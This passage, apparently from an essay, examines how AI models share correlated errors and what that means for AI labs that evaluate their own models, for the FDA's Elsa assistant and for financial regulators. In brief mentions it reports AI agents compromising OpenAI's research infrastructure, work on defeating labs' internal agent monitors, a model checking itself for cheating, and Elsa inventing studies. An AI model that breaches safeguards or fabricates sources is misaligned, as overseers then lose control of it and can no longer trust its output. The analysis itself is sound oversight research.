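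Wrong labels matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the measured errors. If 5% of the labels in the test of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were wrong, and each model actually erred on 3.3% of cases, independently of the others, then each would appear to be wrong 8% of the time. Their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.56, and both figures would almost exactly match the measured ones.

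That doesn't show that 5% of the labels were wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of labels hardly affected their results, but they tested this on the small models, which make so many real errors that wrong labels matter less. On the dataset of safety-related responses, about 24% of labels would have to be wrong to explain the correlation, which is a lot, though people often disagree about which response is better.

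The format of a test can also produce misleading patterns in models' errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the errors stayed with the letters. This pattern depended mainly on one small model, so it can't explain why leading models share errors.

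Forecasting questions avoid the problem of wrong answer keys because actual events determine the answers. In Spiro's study, the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this is also true of people.

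### When fewer errors matter more

Even if the correlations are real, two accurate models may share fewer errors than two inaccurate ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used a standard formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' rates of accepting false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. By this formula, two of the leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases. Two of the small models would both be wrong in about 16%, even though their errors are much less correlated.

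The formula also shows why switching to another developer's model may not help. Suppose a company's assistant and its checking model each accept 10% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36. Then 4.2% of false claims are accepted by both. A checking model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce that share to 3.3%. But if the new model accepts 15% of false claims, the share at that same correlation is 4.3%, slightly worse than with the original checking model.

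Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 models, using two methods to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With both methods, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

One very good model can also outperform a large panel. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the right answer often lost the vote. In *SynthAVE* (2026), by contrast, a panel of 21 model configurations that labeled product data outperformed each one alone, even though the panel was worth only about 2.6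 independent opinions.

In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations, firms that used the latest models did best at hiring the applicants whom people had rated highest. These models were accurate, but their errors were more correlated than those of models chosen at random. Among the arrangements that used AI, firms did worst when they all used the same model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory would suggest.

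Applicants were worse off when all the models ranked them low. In another simulation, 20 firms each chose a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the models' rankings were unrelated. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but any whom the models had misjudged would have gained little by applying to another firm.

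## AI labs that rely on their own models

An engineer at the chemical company can check the assistant's answer about the tank with another developer's model, even if the two models share many errors. Staff at AI labs, the companies that develop the leading models, use their own company's model for much of their work, often before its public release, and to build and test its successor. A mistake in the chemical company's assistant might lead to a bad valve, while a mistake in a lab's model can affect the next model and the tests that are supposed to catch the mistake.

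### One error at every step

Suppose a lab wants to know how often its new model deletes users' files without permission. The staff do most of the work with the current model, which counts a test run with no recorded result as one where nothing went wrong.

A researcher asks the current model to design the experiment. It proposes 1,000 runs of up to 30 minutes each, with a check for deleted files at the end of each run, but doesn't plan for runs that hit the time limit before the check. It then writes a scoring program that counts those runs as "no deletion". A second copy of the model reviews the program and approves it. 600 runs finish, 12 of them with deleted files, and the other 400 hit the limit. The model reports a deletion rate of 1.2% and drafts a paragraph about it for the lab's safety report.

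If the new model had deleted files in 120 of the 400 unfinished runs, the true rate would be 13.2%, eleven times the reported rate. The new model may also pick up the blind spot if the lab trains it on the old model's code and reports.

The same model handled the design, the program, the review and the analysis, and it had the same blind spot each time, so these four chances to notice the mistake were little better than a single check. But a researcher who looked through the runs would probably wonder why 400 of them stopped at exactly 30 minutes. The danger depends on how much of the work people still look at.

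### What labs give their models to do

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At OpenAI, coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks with little help) did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work in the research organization by mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Neither figure measures how much of the thinking people have handed over. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced, and more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

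Claude also reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Anthropic's engineers had written that code and missed those bugs. But Claude now writes most of the code, so the reviewer mostly has to find Claude's mistakes, which may be harder for it.

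Labs also use models to help evaluate models. Anthropic uses a Claude judge to decide whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, chose between the model's next step and the researcher's. It picked the one from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, 64% of the time.

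Anthropic cautioned that it had deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better. Another reason for caution is that the judge was an AI, and AI judges tend to favor models that make errors similar to their own. Knowing how the session ended should have helped the judge. OpenAI also had an AI agent grade its agents' work, but reported success rates only for tasks whose actual outcome it could establish.

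### Whom the staff ask for help

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work, though more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of it. Many questions they used to ask colleagues now went to Claude first, and one employee estimated asking Claude 80% to 90% of their questions.

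About half said they collaborated with their team as much as before. Another employee depended on their team 80% less, but still went to colleagues for the remaining 20%, which they called crucial. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked fewer questions, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. Asking colleagues less often may help error correction if it leaves them more time for difficult questions, where a second opinion is most useful.

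OpenAI recorded a similar change. Researchers posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as progress because agents now solve problems that used to delay researchers.

When questions move to private chats, colleagues may also lose chances to correct bad answers. If a researcher asks in a shared channel how to score unfinished runs and gets a bad answer, anyone who reads the channel can object. If 20 researchers ask the model separately and get the same bad answer, none of them knows that the others asked. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* said that small favors between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness". Fortune (2026) reported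 that working with agents could become "a lonely experience" for the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team introduced hackathons and pair-programming lunches, and its manager said she learned something every time she watched a colleague work.

Anthropic's staff also worried about losing the skills they need to supervise Claude, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". A security engineer described a clever proposal from Claude whose danger only someone with experience would recognize. Some engineers now occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay in practice.

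These changes in whom people talk to don't establish that their beliefs have become more alike. No lab appears to have published a measurement of belief diversity among its staff, before or after they began to rely on AI. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closest. It consists of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labeled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. But Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agreed, so researchers probably disagree more than this about ordinary proposals. A single benchmark also can't show whether agreement is rising.

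A lab could ask its researchers to predict the results of experiments privately, before and after they consult the lab's model. This would show whether the predictions had converged and whether they had become more accurate.

### A model that chose experiments better than experts

A lab may have good reason to accept some convergence if its model has better judgment than its staff. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose experiments well, separately from whether they can write the code. It used eight AI research problems, including selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested proposed an experiment, a fixed coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model then proposed the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a common AI chip.

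Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many of whom had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to attempt the same problems with the same coding agent. At least two experts tried each problem, and the model was compared with the best attempt. If that expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

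By this measure, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled about every 15 months.

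This is the strongest evidence that a lab should rely on a model's research judgment, at least once someone has chosen the problem. The comparison was demanding because it used the best expert attempt on each problem instead of the average one. However, the problems had quick and reliable scoring, which much of a lab's work lacks. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, was about half as efficient on versions of four problems that hid the scoring method, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. The experts did not attempt these versions and might also have done worse on them.

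The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated an experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. If every team at a lab relied on such a model, they could all mistake chance for progress in the same way.

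Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented method in the 540 model submissions they classified, but the experts' submissions contained none either. The study tested one researcher at a time, so it can't show whether several teams with the same model would choose the same experiments. Suppose five teams are looking for a flaw in a training method, and each has a 20% chance of finding it. If their chances are independent, at least one team will find it 67% of the time. Now suppose a model doubles each team's chance to 40%. A lab with only one team to spare would do better with the model. But if all five teams use it and it leads them to run the same experiments, the lab finds the flaw only 40% of the time. If one of the five goes back to working without the model, the chance rises to 52%.

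### Pressures toward agreement that predate AI

Shared beliefs would be a problem for labs even without AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which researchers, funders and lab employees often know each other socially and live in the same few cities. Much of the money for independent groups comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among its main concerns. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

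A few influential people can affect what many AI researchers study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of research into models' internal workings to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Commercial pressure can also narrow research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed researchers' papers and mostly commented on how a paper would look. Researchers then avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. The lab loses the evidence those projects would have produced, even if nobody's beliefs have changed.

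Safety researchers have had a similar argument online. Critics, including some with experience inside labs, complain that lab employees have incentives to help the company's products succeed and to avoid thinking hard about how a method that works today might fail later. They also say that employees overrate their inside knowledge. As evidence, they point out that employees often underestimate both how quickly AI will improve and how alarming its failures will be. This evidence is mostly personal observation, and outsiders make the same mistakes when forecasting AI progress. Others asked for concrete examples. One critic of the labs accepted that outside communities have distortions too, roughly in the opposite direction, and recommended spending time both inside and outside the labs.

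Some people compare working at an AI lab to having a security clearance. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger that people with access to secrets stop learning from people without it, because they keep wondering what the other person would say if they knew the secrets too. Lab employees who have seen an unreleased model may similarly dismiss an outsider's doubt even when it also applies to that model.

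A shared model could strengthen these pressures. An influential manager can persuade people to study one topic, but a model can also write the code for every experiment on it, and its mistakes may affect both the experiment and the program that scores it. It can also give hundreds of people the same advice on the day the lab starts using it, whereas opinions that spread through conversation take longer and meet some resistance.

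AI could also weaken older pressures to conform. A junior researcher who once needed colleagues' help to test an unpopular idea can now ask an agent. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025 that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, and one researcher described running many copies of Claude to explore different approaches to a problem. A lab may explore more ideas than before if its researchers supply them, but if they also ask Claude for ideas, the lab may just test similar ones faster.

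### What experiments can correct

Labs constantly test their beliefs by experiment, which the members of March's simulated organization cannot do. A researcher who believes a training method works can try it and see it fail, even if every colleague and the model predicted it would succeed.

In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed about 23%. But the result did not carry over cleanly to the larger models in Anthropic's products. Trying the agents' method on a larger model was enough to reveal this, even if nobody doubted the method beforehand.

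Failures can also force a correction. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a system it used for training and paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. The feedback was clear, but it came only after the agents had done something OpenAI's safeguards should have prevented.

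An experiment can correct a belief only if its measurement doesn't depend on that belief. The hypothetical lab ran 1,000 tests and became more confident in its mistake. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the models nearly always built their own tests. Opus 4.5, an older model, mostly built its tests from the data it was training on, and those tests often predicted the real score poorly. A lab whose model designs its safety tests could have the same problem and might not learn the real score until the model was in use.

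### What rivals and outside reviewers can correct

Competition between labs can also correct mistakes. If each lab relies on its own model, a mistake at one may not occur at the others. Labs do make different choices. Google DeepMind, for example, has scaled back some of its research into models' internal workings, the topic Hendrycks associates with Anthropic's influence. But models from different companies share many errors, and staff who move between labs take their beliefs with them. Labs also keep much of their research secret from competitors, so a rival that could spot a mistake may never see it.

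Outside reviewers can see more if a lab lets them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from this automation was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. This mistake resembles the hypothetical lab's mistake with unfinished runs, but it is much smaller, and a person may well have made it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

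Outsiders have also challenged Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and that the gain in staff productivity would have to be roughly ten times what it observed to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this, with a guess that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. Both figures are rough estimates, but Redwood could challenge Anthropic's only because Anthropic had published its reasoning.

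According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR spent 11 weeks that autumn studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speedup to AI. Anthropic's public August report had put the speedup at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and considered a speedup of more than double plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

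METR also compared several labs for its first Frontier Risk Report, described in its *Progress Report* (2026). It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Separately, METR has looked for ways to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their AI agents internally.

Reviewers aren't fully independent of the people they review. METR's founder and several of its researchers used to work at leading labs, as Transformer points out. Reviewers may also use the labs' models. Jaffe and Sherburn don't work for Anthropic, but they used one Anthropic model to run the experiments, another to check for cheating and a third to judge whether the ideas were new. The model that checked for cheating, Opus 5.5, also had the best result, and it flagged none of its own final submissions. People confirmed every submission it did flag, which guards against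 false accusations but not against cheating it missed.

Labs can also limit what reviewers publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways. If METR chose the wrong interpretation, almost nobody outside Anthropic could notice.

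## Regulators that rely on AI assistants

Regulators can demand evidence that a company would not show to an outside reviewer, but some now read that evidence with an AI assistant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs and many medical devices, gave its staff an assistant called Elsa in June 2025. If a drug company writes its application with a similar model, Elsa may miss the same mistakes the company's model did. No public evidence shows that this has led the FDA to a wrong decision, but regulators and the companies they supervise have relied on the same source before. Before the 2008 financial crisis, financial rules and banks both relied on credit ratings, many of which were badly wrong.

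### What Elsa does

The FDA's launch announcement for Elsa lists uses including reviewing clinical trial plans, summarizing reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, writing code and choosing which sites to inspect first. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, quoted a reviewer who said they now did two to three days' work in six minutes. The following month, Makary described a more modest role, saying that most staff were using Elsa for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarizing meetings, according to NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*.

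Elsa originally ran on Anthropic's Claude. Staff don't have to use it, but the FDA says more than 70% did by December 2025. That month the agency gave staff AI agents for longer tasks, including reviewing products before they go on sale and validating those reviews. If the same model does both jobs, the validation may add little.

The FDA released Elsa 4.0 on May 6, 2026. It also merged more than 40 data sources into one platform, HALO, and began connecting Elsa to it so that staff would no longer have to upload documents to each chat. The FDA said that human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analysis and output.

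Most of the people who introduced Elsa have since left the FDA, including Makary and Jeremy Walsh, the chief AI officer, who had both gone by July 2026. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority, but a specialist quoted in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) found it unclear who was in charge of AI at the agency. The FDA later appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI (RAPS, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*). Diamantas then resigned, effective December 4 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The agency still uses AI tools in its own work, according to an FDA page updated on November 16 (FDA, 2026).

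### The errors that staff noticed

In July 2025, CNN spoke to six current and former FDA employees. Three said Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). One of them said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Some found it helpful for meeting notes and summaries, according to Gizmodo. Elsa couldn't open many of the documents reviewers needed, NBC Palm Springs (2025) reported.

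A reviewer told NOTUS that Elsa had made up an FDA guidance document. It was believable enough that colleagues searched for it on the agency's network. The error had spread from one person to several, but they could check it against an independent record.

Other staff had better experiences. A reviewer who uploaded test reports and compared them with international standards told Al-Faruque that Elsa had made only two minor mistakes. This reviewer had checked the answers, and the errors that other staff reported had also been caught, so these accounts can't show how many errors went unnoticed.

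The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, told Engadget that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. It told NOTUS that all such models hallucinate, or make things up, and that the FDA had therefore added training, disclaimers and other safeguards. Makary had not heard the specific complaints.

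Walsh had already described two safeguards in June, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. When staff search a document library, Elsa must cite the documents, which Walsh said prevents it from hallucinating. Walsh also said "a lot of eyes" review anything the FDA sends out.

Requiring an AI assistant to cite its sources makes an invented study much easier to catch. It helps less when the source is the company's own application and the application itself contains the mistake. Having many reviewers also helps less if they all read the same summary.

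### How a check can repeat the applicant's mistake

Suppose a company gives a new drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000. The drug lowers some patients' blood pressure too far, and their doctors record this in four different ways.

| Recorded problem | Patients on the drug | Patients on the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Dizziness | 16 | 8 |
| Falls | 14 | 6 |
| Fainting | 12 | 5 |
| Low blood pressure | 10 | 4 |
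| All four | 52 | 23 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant by itself. But if no patient had more than one of these problems, a difference as large as the total would arise by chance only about once in 1,000 trials.

The company's AI model drafts the safety summary. It treats the four problems separately and concludes that none is clearly more common with the drug. An employee asks the same model to check the draft. It confirms that every number is right, and the company submits the application.

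An FDA reviewer then asks Elsa to summarize the side effects. Elsa's model tends to organize side effects in the same way, so it keeps the four categories and cites the correct table for each number. The reviewer checks the citations, finds no mistakes and writes a memo saying the drug has no clear effect on blood pressure. A senior colleague reads the memo but not the tables. None of the two models and three people involved so far has added up the four rows.

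Experienced reviewers know to group related side effects, so many would catch this mistake. The danger is greater with mistakes that reviewers have not learned to look for.

The check can be weaker if Elsa's model is similar to the company's. Suppose the company's model gets 100 of 1,000 such judgments wrong, Elsa's model is equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. By the formula Gorbett and colleagues used for two models' shared errors, Elsa's model would repeat 46 of those 100 mistakes, compared with 10 if the two models' errors were unrelated.

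The FDA could easily miss this weakness when testing Elsa. If the agency planted mistakes typical of human authors, Elsa might catch 90 out of 100, but it would catch only 54 out of 100 mistakes in drafts by the similar model.

### Whether this has happened

No public report describes an FDA review in which Elsa missed a mistake because the applicant had used a similar model, but the conditions for it exist. Drug companies use AI on regulated documents, and some use models from the same developers as the FDA. Health Data Management's *Enveda urges drug developers to reuse its AI manufacturing-record checker* (2026) reports that the drug developer Enveda worked with Anthropic on a tool that checks manufacturing records. Human quality reviewers handle the issues the tool flags, but a mistake it doesn't flag may not get the same attention. AI mistakes can also enter earlier, during research.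 In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (2026), Mukherjee describes an AI agent that made a small error and kept going, and asks what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision.

A shared error of this kind would be hard to find afterwards. Investigators would need to know which models the company and the reviewer had used, and what each had asked them. If a drug turned out to be harmful years later, investigators might see only that the company and the reviewer had overlooked the same thing, which also happened often before AI.

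Connecting Elsa to HALO could reduce the problem or make it worse. Athni warns in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that an error in finding or combining data could now spread through the whole review, and that reviewers who rarely read the original evidence may lose the skill to spot errors. But HALO makes it easier to compare an application with evidence from elsewhere, such as earlier applications and injury reports for similar devices. Like the temperature readings from the chemical company's tanks, this evidence can contradict what the applicant wrote, even if the applicant and the FDA use the same model.

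### A new model for the whole agency

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses of Claude. The following Monday, HHS cut off its employees' access to Claude and the Treasury announced that it would stop using it, The Jerusalem Post reported. HHS staff could still use ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*. Claude stayed available for a time inside Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant, but a notice on an internal FDA website said Google's Gemini would become the main model, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*.

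An FDA employee told NOTUS that Claude was by far the most useful model for serious scientific work, and that losing it would "wipe out 18 months of efforts" to train reviewers. Having to retrain people can keep an organization in a competency trap, though here the staff had no choice about switching. *Elsa's AI Model Migration* (Chew and Yang, 2026), by two lawyers who write for companies that run clinical trials, criticized the speed of the change and how little the public knew about it.

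The change may have accidentally made the FDA's checks more independent of companies that draft with Claude and less independent of those that draft with Gemini. It also shows how quickly one decision can change the advice that thousands of reviewers receive. If the new model had a blind spot that Claude didn't have, reviewers across the agency could have picked it up within weeks.

### What an understaffed agency gains

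HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them the next month, according to Athni. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026. An overworked reviewer may skip parts of an application, and for those parts a check that misses some mistakes is better than no check.

We can see how much better by returning to the 100 mistakes the company's model made. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of the mistakes in whatever they read, no matter which ones the models miss.

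| Who checks the application | Mistakes missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Reviewer with time to read everything | 30 |
| Reviewer with time to read half | 65 |
| Similar model alone | 46 |
| Similar model and a reviewer who reads half | 30 |
| Unrelated model and a reviewer who reads half | 6.5 |
| Similar model and a reviewer who reads everything | 14 |

Even a similar model cuts the overworked reviewer's missed mistakes by more than half. The reviewer with enough time also benefits, as long as they keep reading carefully. If they trust the model so much that they overlook more than 65% of the mistakes it missed, they do worse than they did without it.

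The case for Elsa is therefore strongest where the FDA can't find enough people. It is weaker if the agency uses AI as a reason to leave jobs unfilled, because a similar model combined with half of a reviewer's attention does only as well as one reviewer who has time to read everything.

Robert Califf, who led the FDA under two earlier presidents, told NOTUS that AI could free reviewers from tedious work and give them more time to look for fabricated data. The extra checking would directly improve error correction. AI assistance also made reviewers more accurate in the study of court rulings described earlier.

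The government's evidence is mostly about speed. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* describes a system that removes private information from public records. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies now use in place of "artificial intelligence".) The system processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions. In the pages people checked, it had left no name, personal address or identifying number visible. HHS also says that human analysts approve every suggestion. At five seconds each, approving that many redactions would take about 207 hours, so either the analysts took far longer than the system or they spent very little time on each one.

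Removing names is also easier to check than judging whether a drug is safe. The FDA does not appear to have published a comparison of the errors its reviewers catch with and without Elsa.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is a letter grade that expresses a private agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began using ratings to help set how much capital brokers needed to absorb losses on bonds. In 2001 bank regulators adopted a similar rule for securities backed by mortgages and other loans. A bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages it held. For every $100 of mortgage securities, it needed $1.60 if they were rated AAA or AA, the top two grades, and $16 if they were rated BB, a much lower grade.

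The regulator's safety margin therefore depended on the same grade that had persuaded many investors to buy the security. If the grade was too high, a bank that bought the security took on more risk than it realized and held too little capital to cover it. The banks that created these securities could learn how the agencies' models worked and design securities that barely earned the grade they wanted.

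In 2011 the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, called the rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown." Moody's, one of those agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The commission found that Moody's had not sufficiently allowed for a sharp fall in house prices or for worsening lending standards. It also blamed pressure from the financial firms that paid for the ratings. Three of the four dissenting members also listed credit rating failures among the causes of the crisis.

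In Section 939A of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, Congress had already required federal agencies to find where their rules relied on credit ratings and replace those references with other standards. Under the bank regulators' new rules, a bank that wants to buy a bond as "investment grade" must judge for itself that the risk of default is low. It may still look at ratings but can't rely on them alone. For mortgage securities, the regulators replaced ratings with a formula that uses data on the underlying loans. Banks that use this formula still share a method, so an error in it could affect them all.

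The comparison with Elsa fails in several ways. The law directly rewarded banks for holding highly rated securities, whereas no FDA rule gives a company credit because an AI model approved its application. Banks that sold securities paid the rating agencies and could switch to a competitor, but drug companies don't choose or pay for the model behind Elsa. FDA reviewers can examine the trial data and demand more, while many investors had little information besides the rating. Unlike most drug errors, financial errors also spread, because one bank's forced sales lower the value of other banks' assets.

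A shared AI model is in one respect harder to supervise than credit ratings were. Ratings were public and the rules named them, so anyone could see that banks and regulators relied on the same source. A drug company and the regulator's reviewer may use the same model without either knowing that the other does.

### Warnings from financial authorities

Financial regulators worry about a similar dependence on AI. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike. In October 2025 it published a report on how authorities could monitor such risks, focusing particularly on firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers. The board found that most monitoring was at an early stage and that authorities lacked good data.

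In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and lend too much to the wrong borrowers. It compared this to the mispricing of risk before 2008, but did not report that it had happened with AI. The Bank also said that AI could help firms manage risk better.

The two bodies treat dependence on a supplier as a separate problem from firms making similar decisions, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. A bank with a backup contract can keep working if its AI supplier fails. But if the backup model makes the same errors, the bank will go on approving the same bad loans.

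### Testing AI companies with their own models

Bodies that oversee AI companies may use a model to help review that same model. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models, often before their release. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 to explore using their AI in public services. Such agreements can give a government better access to the companies' models and staff, but they also make it a potential customer of companies it has to judge.

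The institute also publishes Inspect, a free program that many researchers use to test AI models. One of Inspect's standard tools has a model grade written answers. According to its 2025 documentation, the tool uses the model being tested as the grader unless the tester chooses another. This is convenient for simple questions with a reference answer, but without a reference answer, the model will probably mark its own mistakes as correct. Testers can choose a different model or have several models vote, though models from different companies still share many errors.

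A rule against using any assessed company's model would also have drawbacks. The best models come from the companies that most need testing, and a weaker grader might make enough errors to make the test worse. Neither the institute nor its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, appears to have published a rule on when staff may use a company's model to assess that company.

When Elsa ran on Claude, the FDA didn't want Anthropic's engineers to see its files, a reviewer told NOTUS. The models behind Elsa also don't train on what companies submit. Such precautions protect confidential data, but they can't stop the model from making the same mistakes as the model an applicant uses. Califf was more concerned about conflicts of interest. He warned that an agency may miss the best methods if it avoids technology companies, but may end up favoring those companies if it works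 with them carelessly.

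## Tested ways of keeping independent judgment

An organization whose staff share an AI assistant can still choose when they consult it, who learns from whom and who must act when something looks wrong. Researchers have tested several such safeguards on people, on AI agents or in simulations. Some keep ideas varied, and others keep people's errors independent. One of the more effective safeguards instead gives one team member the job of looking for errors and the power to fix them.

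### Loosely connected groups

Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, changed March's simulation so that members learn directly from each other instead of through an organizational code. Members work in small groups, and each has links to six others. In every period, each member considers only the contacts whose beliefs perform better than their own and, on each of 100 questions, adopts the majority view among them with probability 0.3.

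The questions come in sets of five, and a set earns points only if all five answers are right, much as one bad part can make a design fail. A member starts out right on a third of the questions, so the chance of starting with a whole set right is (1/3)⁵, or one in 243.

Fang and colleagues then replaced some of the links within groups with random links to other groups. Members ended up with the most accurate beliefs when about 10% of the links crossed between groups. With more of these links, members learned faster but ended up with less accurate beliefs. The average final score was 36.7 out of 100 when everyone had a link to everyone else, and close to zero when the groups had no contact.

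The isolated groups had too little to learn from, because in a group of seven there is only about a 3% chance that anyone starts with a given set right. Members of the fully connected organization could learn from many more people, but their beliefs became alike very quickly. Everyone followed the same early leaders, who were right about a few sets and wrong about many others, so correct beliefs could vanish before they spread. Groups with a few outside links had time to develop their own answers and could still pick up better ones from elsewhere.

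A company could apply this by having teams work on a hard problem separately for a few weeks before comparing answers. Fang and colleagues make a similar suggestion for teams that develop new products. The company would learn more slowly and pay for some work twice. The simulation also assumes that people can tell which colleagues are better informed overall. And the teams' ideas won't stay different for long if they all ask the same assistant the same question.

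### Judging before consulting

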